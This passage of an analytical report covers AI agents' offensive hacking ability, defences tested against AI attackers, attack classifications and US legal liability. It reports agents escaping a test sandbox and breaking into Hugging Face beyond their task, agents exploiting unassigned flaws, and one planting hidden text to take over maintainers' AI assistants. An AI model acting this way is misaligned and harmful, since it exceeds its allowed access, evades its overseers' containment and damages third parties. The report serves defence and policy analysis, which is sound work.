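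There is also some evidence that agents have improved more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of the evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. Zero Energy gave the agents no reason to avoid detection, so it can't show whether they would have succeeded.

Other conditions made the agents' task harder. AISI gave the agents no internet access, so they couldn't look up a recently published flaw or download a new tool. This also ruled out a repeat of July, when agents with open internet access targeted real developers. No one was available to help an agent that got stuck. AISI says better software around the models or a larger budget could also improve the results.

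AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because they could hardly have done what they did with less. But the results may overstate the danger to real companies, because the same agents might have succeeded much less often if the network had had a working router and a security team on duty.

Irregular's assessment is more cautious. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. The two organisations may simply mean different things by the word. A network with a faulty router, missing updates and Credential Guard turned off is hardened compared with The Last Ones, but there is clearly room to harden it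 further. (OpenAI has classified both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of its own scale for hacking ability.)

### What twelve successes in twelve runs establish

Succeeding in all twelve attempts doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed every time, even on this network. If its true success rate were *p*, the probability of twelve successes in a row would be *p*¹². A model with a 90% success rate would therefore have a 28% chance of a perfect record. With a 78% success rate, the chance falls to 5%, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the model's success rate is about 78%.

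The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes. Counting the run interrupted by an infrastructure fault as a failure would lower this to about 66%, but there is no good reason to count it against the model.

These bounds are high enough to show that the models weren't just lucky. Both are above the best estimate for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where a route was certain to exist. They apply only to this network, with these protections and this starting position, and assume that the runs were independent, which seems fair if each agent began afresh with no notes from earlier attempts.

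Every run was against the same network, so the results can't show what share of hardened networks an agent could take over. If the outcome depended on the router error or a missing update, it did so in every run, and AISI could not have found this out by repeating the test. It would have learned more about that share from one run on each of twelve different networks.

The results also don't show what attacks would cost at scale. A criminal would pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If each attempt cost $168 and one in ten succeeded against real companies, a successful attack would cost $1,680 on average. That would still be cheap for an extortionist, which is one reason a modest success rate could be worrying.

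### From the range to real companies

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise the networks of some British companies on their own.

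Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's second judgement, that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He bases this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. His view is plausible, since Unit 42's extortion victim had left passwords in its code, and Hugging Face had probably given one account far too many rights for years. A network that specialists designed from scratch should have neither weakness.

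A real network might also slow an agent down. It is usually much bigger, so the agent has more to search, and undocumented old systems can mislead an intruder as well as help one. Employees may notice that something is wrong. It is hard to say in general whether these differences favour the attacker, partly because that depends on whether anyone at the company reads its alerts promptly.

Attackers currently have to get round OpenAI's safeguards to use an Astra model. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. In a July comparison, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, but cautioned that open models might not reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The jump to the Astra models makes their progress even harder to predict.

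### Agents and professional testers on a live network

A range can't show how agents compare with people unless people attack it too. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate and is not based on a published trial of human testers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents and people directly on a live university network with about 8,000 machines, some 400 times as many as in The Last Ones. They tested ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own new system, ARTEMIS, which manages a team of agents and checks the flaws they report.

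ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Agents were good at going through the network systematically and attacking several machines at once. They struggled with programs that have windows and buttons instead of a command line, which is a handicap on networks where many systems are managed that way.

The agents also reported more flaws that didn't exist. The GTG-1002 operators had similar trouble with Claude. False reports barely matter on Zero Energy, where a hash is either right or wrong and a false claim gets no credit. On a real network, somebody has to check each report, and a company that has paid for a list of its flaws may waste days on false ones.

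The overall ranking doesn't separate flaws that anyone on the internet could exploit from those that required a place on the university's network, so ARTEMIS's score doesn't show how good it is at initial access. Finding a flaw is also a smaller achievement than taking over a network. The study shows that agents could compete with professionals at finding weaknesses in a real, untidy network, which AISI's ranges can't test. Zero Energy shows that later models could combine weaknesses into a complete attack, though on a small network with nobody defending it.

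Agents were also cheaper. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The median Zero Energy runs cost about $11 an hour with GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. Its median run cost $168, which would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time at the rate Lin and colleagues give. A fair comparison would need professionals to attack Zero Energy from the same starting position, with the same faulty router, though few testers could take over three forests in an afternoon.

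## Defences tested against AI attackers

Nobody was defending the simulated companies in AISI's tests. Other researchers have tested AI attackers against either a second AI agent that protects the network or decoys that waste the attacker's time. These defences often worked, sometimes completely, but most of the trials were small and gave the defender advantages that a real company may not have.

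### An AI agent on each side

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, pitted attacking agents against defending ones. Its enterprise scenario simulates a technology company with about 20 machines in seven network segments, including a DMZ, one for workstations and one for the servers that manage accounts. The attacking agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, received a machine to work from and the addresses of systems in the DMZ, but no network plan or company accounts. It therefore had to get past an outer firewall, unlike the agents in The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

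The defending agent had a plan of the whole network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools. It started 30 minutes before the attacker. The researchers tried both Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders. Alias2-mini is a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which, judging by the name, makes alias2-mini, so they have an interest in how well it does. They also used a second network of about 15 machines that links a healthcare provider and a government agency.

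| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 found |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
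| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In its successful attack on the undefended technology company, the attacker exploited no software flaws. It logged in to the outer firewall with a default account, then found that the company's monitoring tools, which could run commands on other machines, still had their factory passwords. It copied the password data for all 22 user accounts.

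After detecting 6,192 password guesses, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every user's password and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools, which had recorded the commands it used to set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the tools, read a new administrator password in the logs and took over the accounts again.

The researchers credit this defender with tripling the time to compromise and cutting the number of lost machines by 45%, but both figures look generous. One undefended session also ended with six machines compromised, although crashing workstations had held the attacker back. In the defended company, the attacker stole the password data, which gave it the most valuable credentials, about four and a half hours into the twelve.

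alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. It also removed malicious software left by an earlier intruder. But it changed no passwords, and the attacker had copied the password data within an hour and three-quarters. Around the fourth hour alias2-mini switched off password logins on its own machine without setting up a key, and locked itself out. The researchers had written its instructions for Opus 4.6, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

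On the second network, the Opus 4.6 defender added 17 firewall rules during its head start. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker then tried for six hours to get around the block and failed. The alias2-mini defender got the same score, even though it put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on repeated logins stopped the attacker.

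### Head starts and unreachable servers

The researchers also ran one-hour trials on MHBench, an open-source platform for simulated networks, in which the attacker had to collect flags planted on the machines. They reported what the defenders cost for these trials.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Cost (Opus 4.6 / alias2-mini) | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost (Opus 4.6 / alias2-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
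| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 / $7.88 | 18–21 of 30 | $1.85–2.30 / $2.65–15 |
| An agent on every machine | 0 | $11 / $51 | 0 | $63 / $2.15 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | $2.81 / $6.41 | 0 | $1.31 / $2.05 |

Thirty alias2-mini agents cost only $2.15, while six agents using the other model cost $51. A single agent that controlled everything was cheap with either model. A defending agent on only one machine achieved little, because the attacker could use the same flaw on the machine next to it.

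Speed decided these trials, because the defenders finished their first round of protection in 3 to 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to get its first flag. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set the machines to refuse nearly all connections, which left every server unreachable. Scores were based on stolen flags and not on whether anyone could still use the servers, so the defenders would have scored just as well by shutting the servers down.

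The 30-minute head start on the larger networks gave the defender a similar advantage. On the two-organisation network, the new firewall rules were in place before the attacker's first scans arrived. A head start can be realistic, since a real company has years to prepare, but the company doesn't know when an attack will begin and can't shut out its own staff while it waits.

A fairer trial would include simulated staff and customers, and penalise the defender for interrupting them. It would vary the head start from none to several days, and give the attacker the same amount of time with and without a defender. The attacker took only three machines in its first session against the undefended two-organisation network, which lasted just over four hours, so the fact that alias2-mini lost none in a similar time is weak evidence that its defence worked. Each defended result on the two larger networks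 also comes from a single session, and these results vary a lot from run to run.

Future tests should also use a quieter attacker. The researchers told theirs to avoid notice, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords so noisily that they think their results overstate how well defenders detect intruders.

The paper's summary reports that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, but that range omits the worst results. The 55% appears to come from dividing the six machines lost when Opus 4.6 was defending by the eleven lost with no defender. By that measure, the attacker's success against alias2-mini at the technology company was 100%.

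A defending agent with administrator access everywhere is also a valuable target. In one early run, the attacking and defending agents shared a host. The attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to bypass the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

British agencies want companies to use AI in defence anyway. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a note on joint work with the NCSC, lists protecting systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The NCSC has also proposed a "Cyber Shield" in which some agents look for weaknesses and others defend in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack, especially in places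 such as hospitals. The locked-out defender and the unreachable servers are small examples of such disruption.

### How decoys work on agents

A honeypot is a fake system set up to attract intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so most activity there is suspicious, and it produces far fewer false alarms than ordinary monitoring. A honeytoken is a fake credential that works the same way. A company might leave a fake administrator password in a settings file, and anyone who tries it has probably been reading files they shouldn't. Agents that try every credential they find on other systems, as GTG-1002's did, should be easy to catch this way.

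However, fixed decoys don't distract a capable agent for long. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 decoys, including misleading files and hidden instructions, around vulnerable web applications. Agents ignored six that were unrelated to the attack in progress and dropped five after one or two checks. They passed over the other two because they already had a working attack on the real application.

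AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, builds the decoy while the agent explores it. Hints in the application's web pages point to a maintenance login, which leads to a fake operating system. If the agent opens a settings file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates one, which might include the address of an internal database and an account name. A conventional program records these details and uses them to answer later commands, so the agent finds the same file when it looks again. The researchers trained the model on simulated attacks, choosing at each step the output that kept the attacker exploring longest.

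The test of AgentSnare used four attacking models and 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real, known web flaws. Each model had three attempts at each application. With no defence, at least one attempt succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. Fixed decoys left that number unchanged. Cowrie, an established honeypot with scripted replies, reduced it to 19, HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model, reduced it to 13, and AgentSnare reduced it to zero.

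Half of all the agents' actions took place in the AgentSnare decoy. The agents reported success 724 times, and 648 of those reports relied on fake evidence from the decoy. The decoy responded in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once, and its model ran on a single graphics card. A commercial model would have cost between $0.31 and $3.61 per trapped agent.

The real application stayed vulnerable and reachable throughout. Each attempt was limited to 200 actions, and an attacker that continued for longer might eventually have gone back to the real target.

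### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by moving the attacker away from the real application. Before the application goes online, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents read its code. One lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, and the other designs fake pages and honeytokens. Once the application is online, an ordinary program in front of it monitors each visitor's requests. If a visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a fake page or sends an attack to one of the listed places, the program treats them as a confirmed attacker and sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own storage and a fake secret.

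Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 CVE-Bench applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026, broke into 20 without the defence and none with it. However, nine of ARTEX's 40 defended tasks had no valid run, seven of them because ARTEX used a web tool that the rules forbade. A better test used 20 applications that had played no part in designing the defence. ARTEX broke into 15 of these without the defence and none with it.

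On 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20, ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. The program typically identified ARTEX within about six requests and half a minute. The plans for a typical application cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes.

The copy may not have been necessary. A program that can identify an attacker after six requests could block the attacker instead, but Roh and colleagues did not test that. A copy might keep the attacker busy and unaware for longer, but blocking might protect the application equally well.

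The test also made attackers unusually easy to follow, because all of an attacker's traffic came through one entrance. An attacker on the internet can change addresses and start again as a new visitor. The system might also mistake innocent visitors for attackers. This never happened in 117 runs with a program that imitated a harmless visitor, but the program only followed links and never logged in or uploaded anything. A customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the fake site, because nothing moves visitors back to the real one.

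### Agents that suspect a trap

Agents that recognise one decoy can still fall for others. In ten of its reports on the defended applications, ARTEX called something a decoy or trap, and in five of those it still presented another planted secret as genuine. In one run it worked out from a failed login that an administrator password was a decoy, then reported a fake key from the same file.

Opus 4.8 was harder to fool and never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, but the defence still stopped most of its attacks. An agent that ignores every fake page can still give itself away by attacking the real application, and in the ARTEX runs the most common trigger was an attack on one of the predicted places. But the planning agents had named the part that was actually vulnerable in only 22 of 39 plans. Where they missed it, the defence relied on the attacker first touching a decoy or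 another predicted place, so a careful agent that went straight to the real flaw might get through.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, an attacking agent designed to detect honeypots. Rouxii still spent about 40% of its actions in the decoy. Of its success reports, 78% relied on fake evidence, compared with 97% for the same model without the honeypot-detecting design. Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications when AgentSnare was in place and three when there was no defence. If AgentSnare had no effect, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three differences would favour it.

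Both decoy systems protect web applications, so they are mainly relevant to initial access. Neither test included an intruder moving through a company's network with stolen credentials.

### Interrupting an insider-style compromise

Several older measures apply to that later part of an attack, whether the intruder is a human or an AI. The evidence for them comes mostly from individual incidents, because none of these experiments compared the same network with and without each measure.

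Zero trust means checking every request instead of trusting it because of where on the network it comes from. The example company's database accepts connections from the accounts staff's computers. Under zero trust, it would also check who was asking, whether the device belonged to the company and whether that person needed the records. An intruder using a clerk's network address would gain little, which interrupts lateral movement. Zero trust assumes that attackers will get in. NCSC New Zealand recommends planning on that assumption, partly because AI leaves less time to patch new flaws.

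In the Hugging Face attack, the agents got past the restrictions on the source code by joining the VPN, which shows why network position is a poor test for granting access. But they also held a genuine key to the code, so a system that checked only the key would have let them in too. To keep them out, it would have had to detect that the request came from an outsider's container.

Dividing a network into segments also interrupts lateral movement at the boundaries between them. In the undefended 30-machine trial, the attacker never found the one route into the database segment and did not capture the last ten flags. At the simulated technology company, seven segments did not help much because the attacker had obtained logins for the firewalls between them.

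The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos often failed to progress in AISI's tests when it met network segmentation or greater complexity, particularly between office and industrial systems. However, a newer version completed the industrial test range the next month.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, which limits how long an intruder can use stolen ones. The agents at Hugging Face waited almost 27 hours before using the VPN key, so a key that expired after a day would have been useless by then. They might have used it sooner if they had known it would expire, or taken a fresh one from the same cluster. Expiry is less effective against fast agents, which can share a stolen credential within minutes. An intruder who still controls a machine can also often request a new credential.

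Phishing-resistant login protects against attackers who get into a network by tricking employees out of their credentials. With a passkey, the employee's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a challenge from the genuine website. The signature works only for that site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful, and a caller posing as the IT help desk has no code to ask for. Mandiant's figures on voice phishing are evidence of the problem, but they don't measure how well passkeys solve it. Passkeys also don't protect session tokens from theft after login, or the keys that programs use, which were the ones that mattered at Hugging Face.

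Outbound filtering limits which outside addresses a machine can contact. It interrupts an intruder's ability to control a hijacked machine remotely and to send data out. It works best on machines that need to contact almost no outside addresses. Roh and colleagues used it to contain ARTEX, which was allowed to contact only its model's provider, and they report that the filter blocked and logged every other outbound connection attempt. OpenAI's filter failed in July because Artifactory was still allowed to connect to the outside. At Hugging Face, even a short list of permitted addresses would have had to include the company's own public site, which the agents used for their commands.

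### Britain's advice of 1 December 2026

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its author, Peter Haigh, tells organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Most of his advice concerns systems that outsiders can reach. As Help Net Security summarises it, organisations should:

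- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and put others behind a VPN or a central login
- know what remains exposed and who is responsible for it
- patch flaws within hours instead of days
- monitor continuously, and plan how to isolate and recover systems
- replace internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside
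- use passkeys where possible, protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack

Haigh acknowledges that these measures are familiar and says only the urgency is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There is a strong case for quick patching when a flaw is already public, as it was in the 2024 GeoServer break-in. But patching can't help before a patch exists, and it would not have protected the simulated technology company, where the attacker needed only passwords. The advice on exposure and administrator accounts is therefore at least as important.

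Moving systems behind a VPN has a similar limit. Strangers can no longer attack each system directly, but the VPN becomes a more valuable target for anyone with stolen credentials, as in the North African break-in. A company that follows this advice should therefore also follow the advice about passkeys.

Haigh is more worried about ordinary networks than hardened ones, especially networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a basic British security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. He does not take the tests as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable. Defenders would still have to act on what they detect, and alias2-mini lost 11 machines to an attacker it had noticed within 20 minutes.

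## How these attacks are classified

An incident responder, a statistician and a prosecutor can classify the same break-in differently because they need to know different things about it. Some schemes classify attacks by the attacker's position or identity, others classify them by method, and the law classifies them by whether someone had permission. Most of these schemes predate AI agents and assume a human attacker with one position and one purpose. The Hugging Face attack fits that assumption badly, so it is a good test of each scheme.

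### Outsiders, insiders and masqueraders

James P. Anderson, an American computer-security consultant, proposed one of the earliest classifications of computer misuse in his 1980 report *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*. He distinguished permission to use a computer from permission to use particular data or programs on it. An external penetrator has no permission to use the computer at all. An internal penetrator is allowed to use the computer but not the data they are after. Someone who has both permissions and abuses them, such as an accounts clerk who copies the payments database to sell it, commits what Anderson called misfeasance.

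One kind of internal penetrator, the masquerader, uses another person's identity. Anderson counted masqueraders as internal even if they had started outside, because a computer can't distinguish them from the real user once they have logged in. He suggested checking the computer's records for possible signs of them, such as activity at odd hours or unusually heavy use. He also described the clandestine user, who has enough control of the machine to avoid leaving such records.

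RFC 4949, an internet security glossary that Robert Shirey published in 2007, defines an inside attack as one by an entity inside the security perimeter that is authorised to use the system but uses it in a way the owner hasn't approved. An outside attack starts outside the perimeter and comes from an unauthorised user. A stranger who uses the clerk's password has no authorisation of their own, so RFC 4949 would class the attack as outside, while Anderson would call the stranger an internal penetrator. Anderson's classification is more useful to a security team deciding which logs to read, while RFC 4949's is better for showing whether the organisation misplaced its trust in someone.

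The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were insiders at OpenAI under both schemes, because OpenAI had given them sandboxes and let them install software through Artifactory. They misused that access to get online. At Hugging Face, they were outsiders throughout by RFC 4949's definition. They became masqueraders in Anderson's scheme when they used a worker's service account, and later when they joined the VPN with the company's key. The agents that took full control of a production machine at least had the means to become clandestine users.

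It is less clear how Anderson would have classified the agents before that. Anyone may use Hugging Face's public site, so an agent that requested a dataset preview arguably had permission to use the computer, but not to read the worker's files. That would make it an internal penetrator even before it had a foothold. This ambiguity comes from public websites and has little to do with AI, since a typical computer in 1980 had a known list of users.

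Agents do make positions change faster. About 700 took part and shared what they stole, so one agent's discovery could turn many others into masqueraders within minutes. In another respect, RFC 4949 applies fairly well to agents. Its definition of an entity already includes automated processes, so an agent can be called an insider without first deciding whether it resembles a person.

### External, internal and partner actors

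VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is Verizon's system for describing incidents so that researchers can count them. Verizon uses it for its yearly breach study. Each record lists the actors, what they did, which assets they affected and how. An actor can be external, internal or a partner. Internal actors include employees and contractors. Partners are organisations that have a business relationship with the victim, such as suppliers and hosting companies.

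These categories depend on the victim, so the July attack needs more than one record. The agents were external to Hugging Face and to the Modal customer whose container they took over. For OpenAI's own systems, the nearest category is "internal", which was designed for staff. An analyst could also record the OpenAI employees who set up the test as internal actors who made an error. Recording only their error would be misleading, because the agents found and exploited flaws that no employee had told them about.

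The partner category doesn't seem to apply, because neither Modal nor the customer is known to have had special access to Hugging Face. The container was only a place to attack from. If it had belonged to a contractor with a Hugging Face VPN account, the attack would have involved a partner's access, and Hugging Face would have had a reason to review what it allows contractors to do.

VERIS also has a field for motive, with options such as money, espionage and grudges, but none obviously fits agents trying to learn how a test's scorer worked. A yearly count of external attackers would group this incident with ordinary criminal break-ins, although nobody inside or outside OpenAI wanted it to happen.

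### Techniques in MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, gives a more detailed description. Four of its techniques cover many of the ways into a company:

- Exploit Public-Facing Application: using a flaw in a system that the internet can reach.
- External Remote Services: coming in through a VPN or another service meant for remote users.
- Valid Accounts: using genuine credentials.
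- Trusted Relationship: going through another organisation, such as an IT contractor, that already has access to the victim.

One action can involve several techniques. A stranger who logs in to the example company's VPN with the clerk's password uses both External Remote Services and Valid Accounts. The catalogue lists Valid Accounts under more than one goal, including initial access and privilege escalation, because a stolen credential can help an intruder achieve each of them.

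At Hugging Face, the agents' use of malicious datasets to get in counts as Exploit Public-Facing Application. Taking the worker's service account and the credential for the cluster access tool counts as Valid Accounts, and enrolling their container in the VPN counts as External Remote Services. Trusted Relationship doesn't fit, for the same reason that the partner category in VERIS doesn't. This mapping describes the intrusion quite well, and other companies can use it to decide what to check. However, a person could have carried out every technique on the list, so a reader couldn't tell from the mapping that the attackers were AI agents.

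MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the GTG-1002 campaign lists a technique called "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence" alongside the one for obtaining ordinary hacking tools. According to the entry, the attackers also sent stolen data out "over Claude", so MITRE treats Claude as part of the route out as well as a tool. This classification suits GTG-1002, in which people acquired a model and used it against targets they had chosen. It suits the Hugging Face attack much less well, because the agents there obtained tools themselves and no human attacker had obtained the agents.

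Some newer schemes mostly classify attacks on AI agents, such as corrupting an agent's memory so that it misbehaves weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which of seven layers of an agent an attack affects and how long the attack takes to work. A company that runs agents needs to know about such attacks, but the scheme would be of little use for describing how an agent broke into Hugging Face. The UK test agent that targeted myNetwork belongs in both kinds of scheme, because it attacked a software project and also hid text meant to take over the maintainers' AI assistants.

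### Who decided to attack

Sorting cases by autonomy and intent helps show what people contributed to an attack. In human-directed misuse, a person chooses the target and directs the steps, using an agent for some of the work. In a delegated attack, a person wants the break-in but leaves most of the steps to the agent. In cases of unintended action, a person gives the agent a different task, and the agent attacks a system to complete it.

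The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly says of the last group that a rogue agent need not be malicious, and may simply pursue its assigned goal with methods it isn't authorized to use. At Hugging Face, the agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. The case still counts as unintended action because the people running the test did not intend the attack.

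It is still a different sort of unintended action from the Medicare break-in, because someone planning a hacking test has more reason to expect trouble than someone asking for a statistic. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the ExploitGym paper had already reported in May that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones they were given. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that research, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw.

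The amount of delegation can also change during an attack. GTG-1002's agents mapped targets with little guidance, while people approved the break-ins. Classifying each stage separately is more accurate, but outsiders often can't do it. A victim's logs can show position and technique, but the records of human instructions are usually held by the attacker or the model's provider, which is why the Spanish case remains so uncertain.

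The table classifies the other main cases by ATT&CK technique. The technique for GTG-1002 comes from MITRE's own entry, and the others are the closest match for what the companies and agencies have described. The table lists the attack on myNetwork under Supply Chain Compromise, a separate technique that covers tampering with software before it reaches the victim.

| Case | VERIS actor, for the victim | Closest ATT&CK way in | Victim's credentials | Autonomy and intent |
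|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | External | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Used | Delegated, with human approvals |
| North African government authority | External | External Remote Services and Valid Accounts | Used | Human-directed |
| myNetwork, in the UK test | External | Supply Chain Compromise (attempted) | None reported | Unintended |
| Medicare statistics portal | External | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Taken, no known use | Unintended |
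| Spanish company | External | Possibly Valid Accounts | Unclear | Apparently delegated |
| Outside service in Meta's test | External | Probably Exploit Public-Facing Application | None reported | Unintended |
| Unit 42's extortion case | External | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Used | Delegated, though a person may have found the way in |
| Anthropic's business systems | External | Possibly Trusted Relationship | Unclear | Delegated, by testers with disputed permission |

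VERIS's main division is by type of actor, which doesn't separate these cases because the actor is external in all of them. The technique column varies more, but it would group GTG-1002 with the Medicare agent, although the first served foreign spies and the second was looking for a figure for spending on skin medicines. Trusted Relationship may not apply to the Anthropic case, because Cathedral may have reached data on the suppliers' computers without using those computers to enter Anthropic's network.

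All three unintended cases in the table came from AI developers' or testers' own work. This may be partly because a developer has the agent's transcripts and can see that nobody asked for the attack. A victim that finds only the intrusion would reasonably assume that a criminal was behind it.

### Authorisation in US law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or exceeds the access they have. These two categories resemble outsiders and insiders, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the second fairly narrowly.

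In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the court ruled that a police sergeant had not violated the CFAA when he used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by getting into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, and not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. The accounts clerk who sells the payments database would probably not violate this part of the CFAA if the job included access to all those records, though the clerk might break other laws. A stranger who logs in as the clerk would be acting without authorisation.

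The Hugging Face agents would fail this test at almost every stage. The public was allowed to use the preview service but not to access the worker's own files. The agents had no right to enter the production network, and a stolen VPN key didn't give them one. The question hardly arises inside OpenAI, because the company owned both the agents and the computers.

Authorisation is only one part of a CFAA case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove in a civil claim against the AI company Perplexity: intentional access, lack of authorisation, information obtained, a protected computer, and at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Hugging Face could probably prove the last three easily, since the agents copied source code from internet-connected computers and the company had to investigate and rebuild its systems.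 It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI accessed those systems intentionally.

### Whether OpenAI could be prosecuted

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988. The worm disabled much of the early internet, and a court upheld the student's conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to do so much damage.

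*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), describes how a prosecutor might use that precedent. One part of the CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". The lawyers suggest it could be reckless to task a highly capable model with exploiting software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has some connection to the outside. They also cite a case in which the court let owners pursue a claim of intentional access against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintended effects.

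The problem with this theory is that recklessness applies only to the damage, while the access itself still has to be intentional. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. But OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its agents offline. Its staff knew in June that agents had used Artifactory to get out of the test, and they let the testing continue. This makes the company look careless, perhaps very careless, but knowing that agents might break into something is different from intending them to.

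A prosecutor could argue that the agents' purpose should count as OpenAI's. The agents chose Hugging Face and worked for days to get in, and the legal news site Above the Law thinks their deliberate search for access satisfies the CFAA. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* concludes instead that the attack looked exactly like a crime but that no defendant had the necessary intent. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI agent breaks in.

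The closest ruling so far came from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wanted to block it. The court held that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the judges' reasoning that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so an agent can't be the offender, however advanced it is.

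The Amazon ruling doesn't clear OpenAI. Perplexity's assistant worked through the customer's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges said that a company with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a site. OpenAI chose the models, the instructions and the environment, and no customer was involved. If anyone accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. The ruling was also preliminary, concerned only with whether Amazon was likely to win, and it didn't address intent when nobody wanted the access.

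Techdirt reports a general view that charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. It also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to charge a Chinese company. An executive order of June 2026 told the department to prioritize cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. The case against the GTG-1002 operators would be much simpler, if they could be arrested, because they intended the break-ins and used Claude to carry them out.

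Anthropic would probably have an even better defence than OpenAI for its models' entry into the three organisations during Irregular's tests, because it had told the models they were offline and apparently believed this itself.

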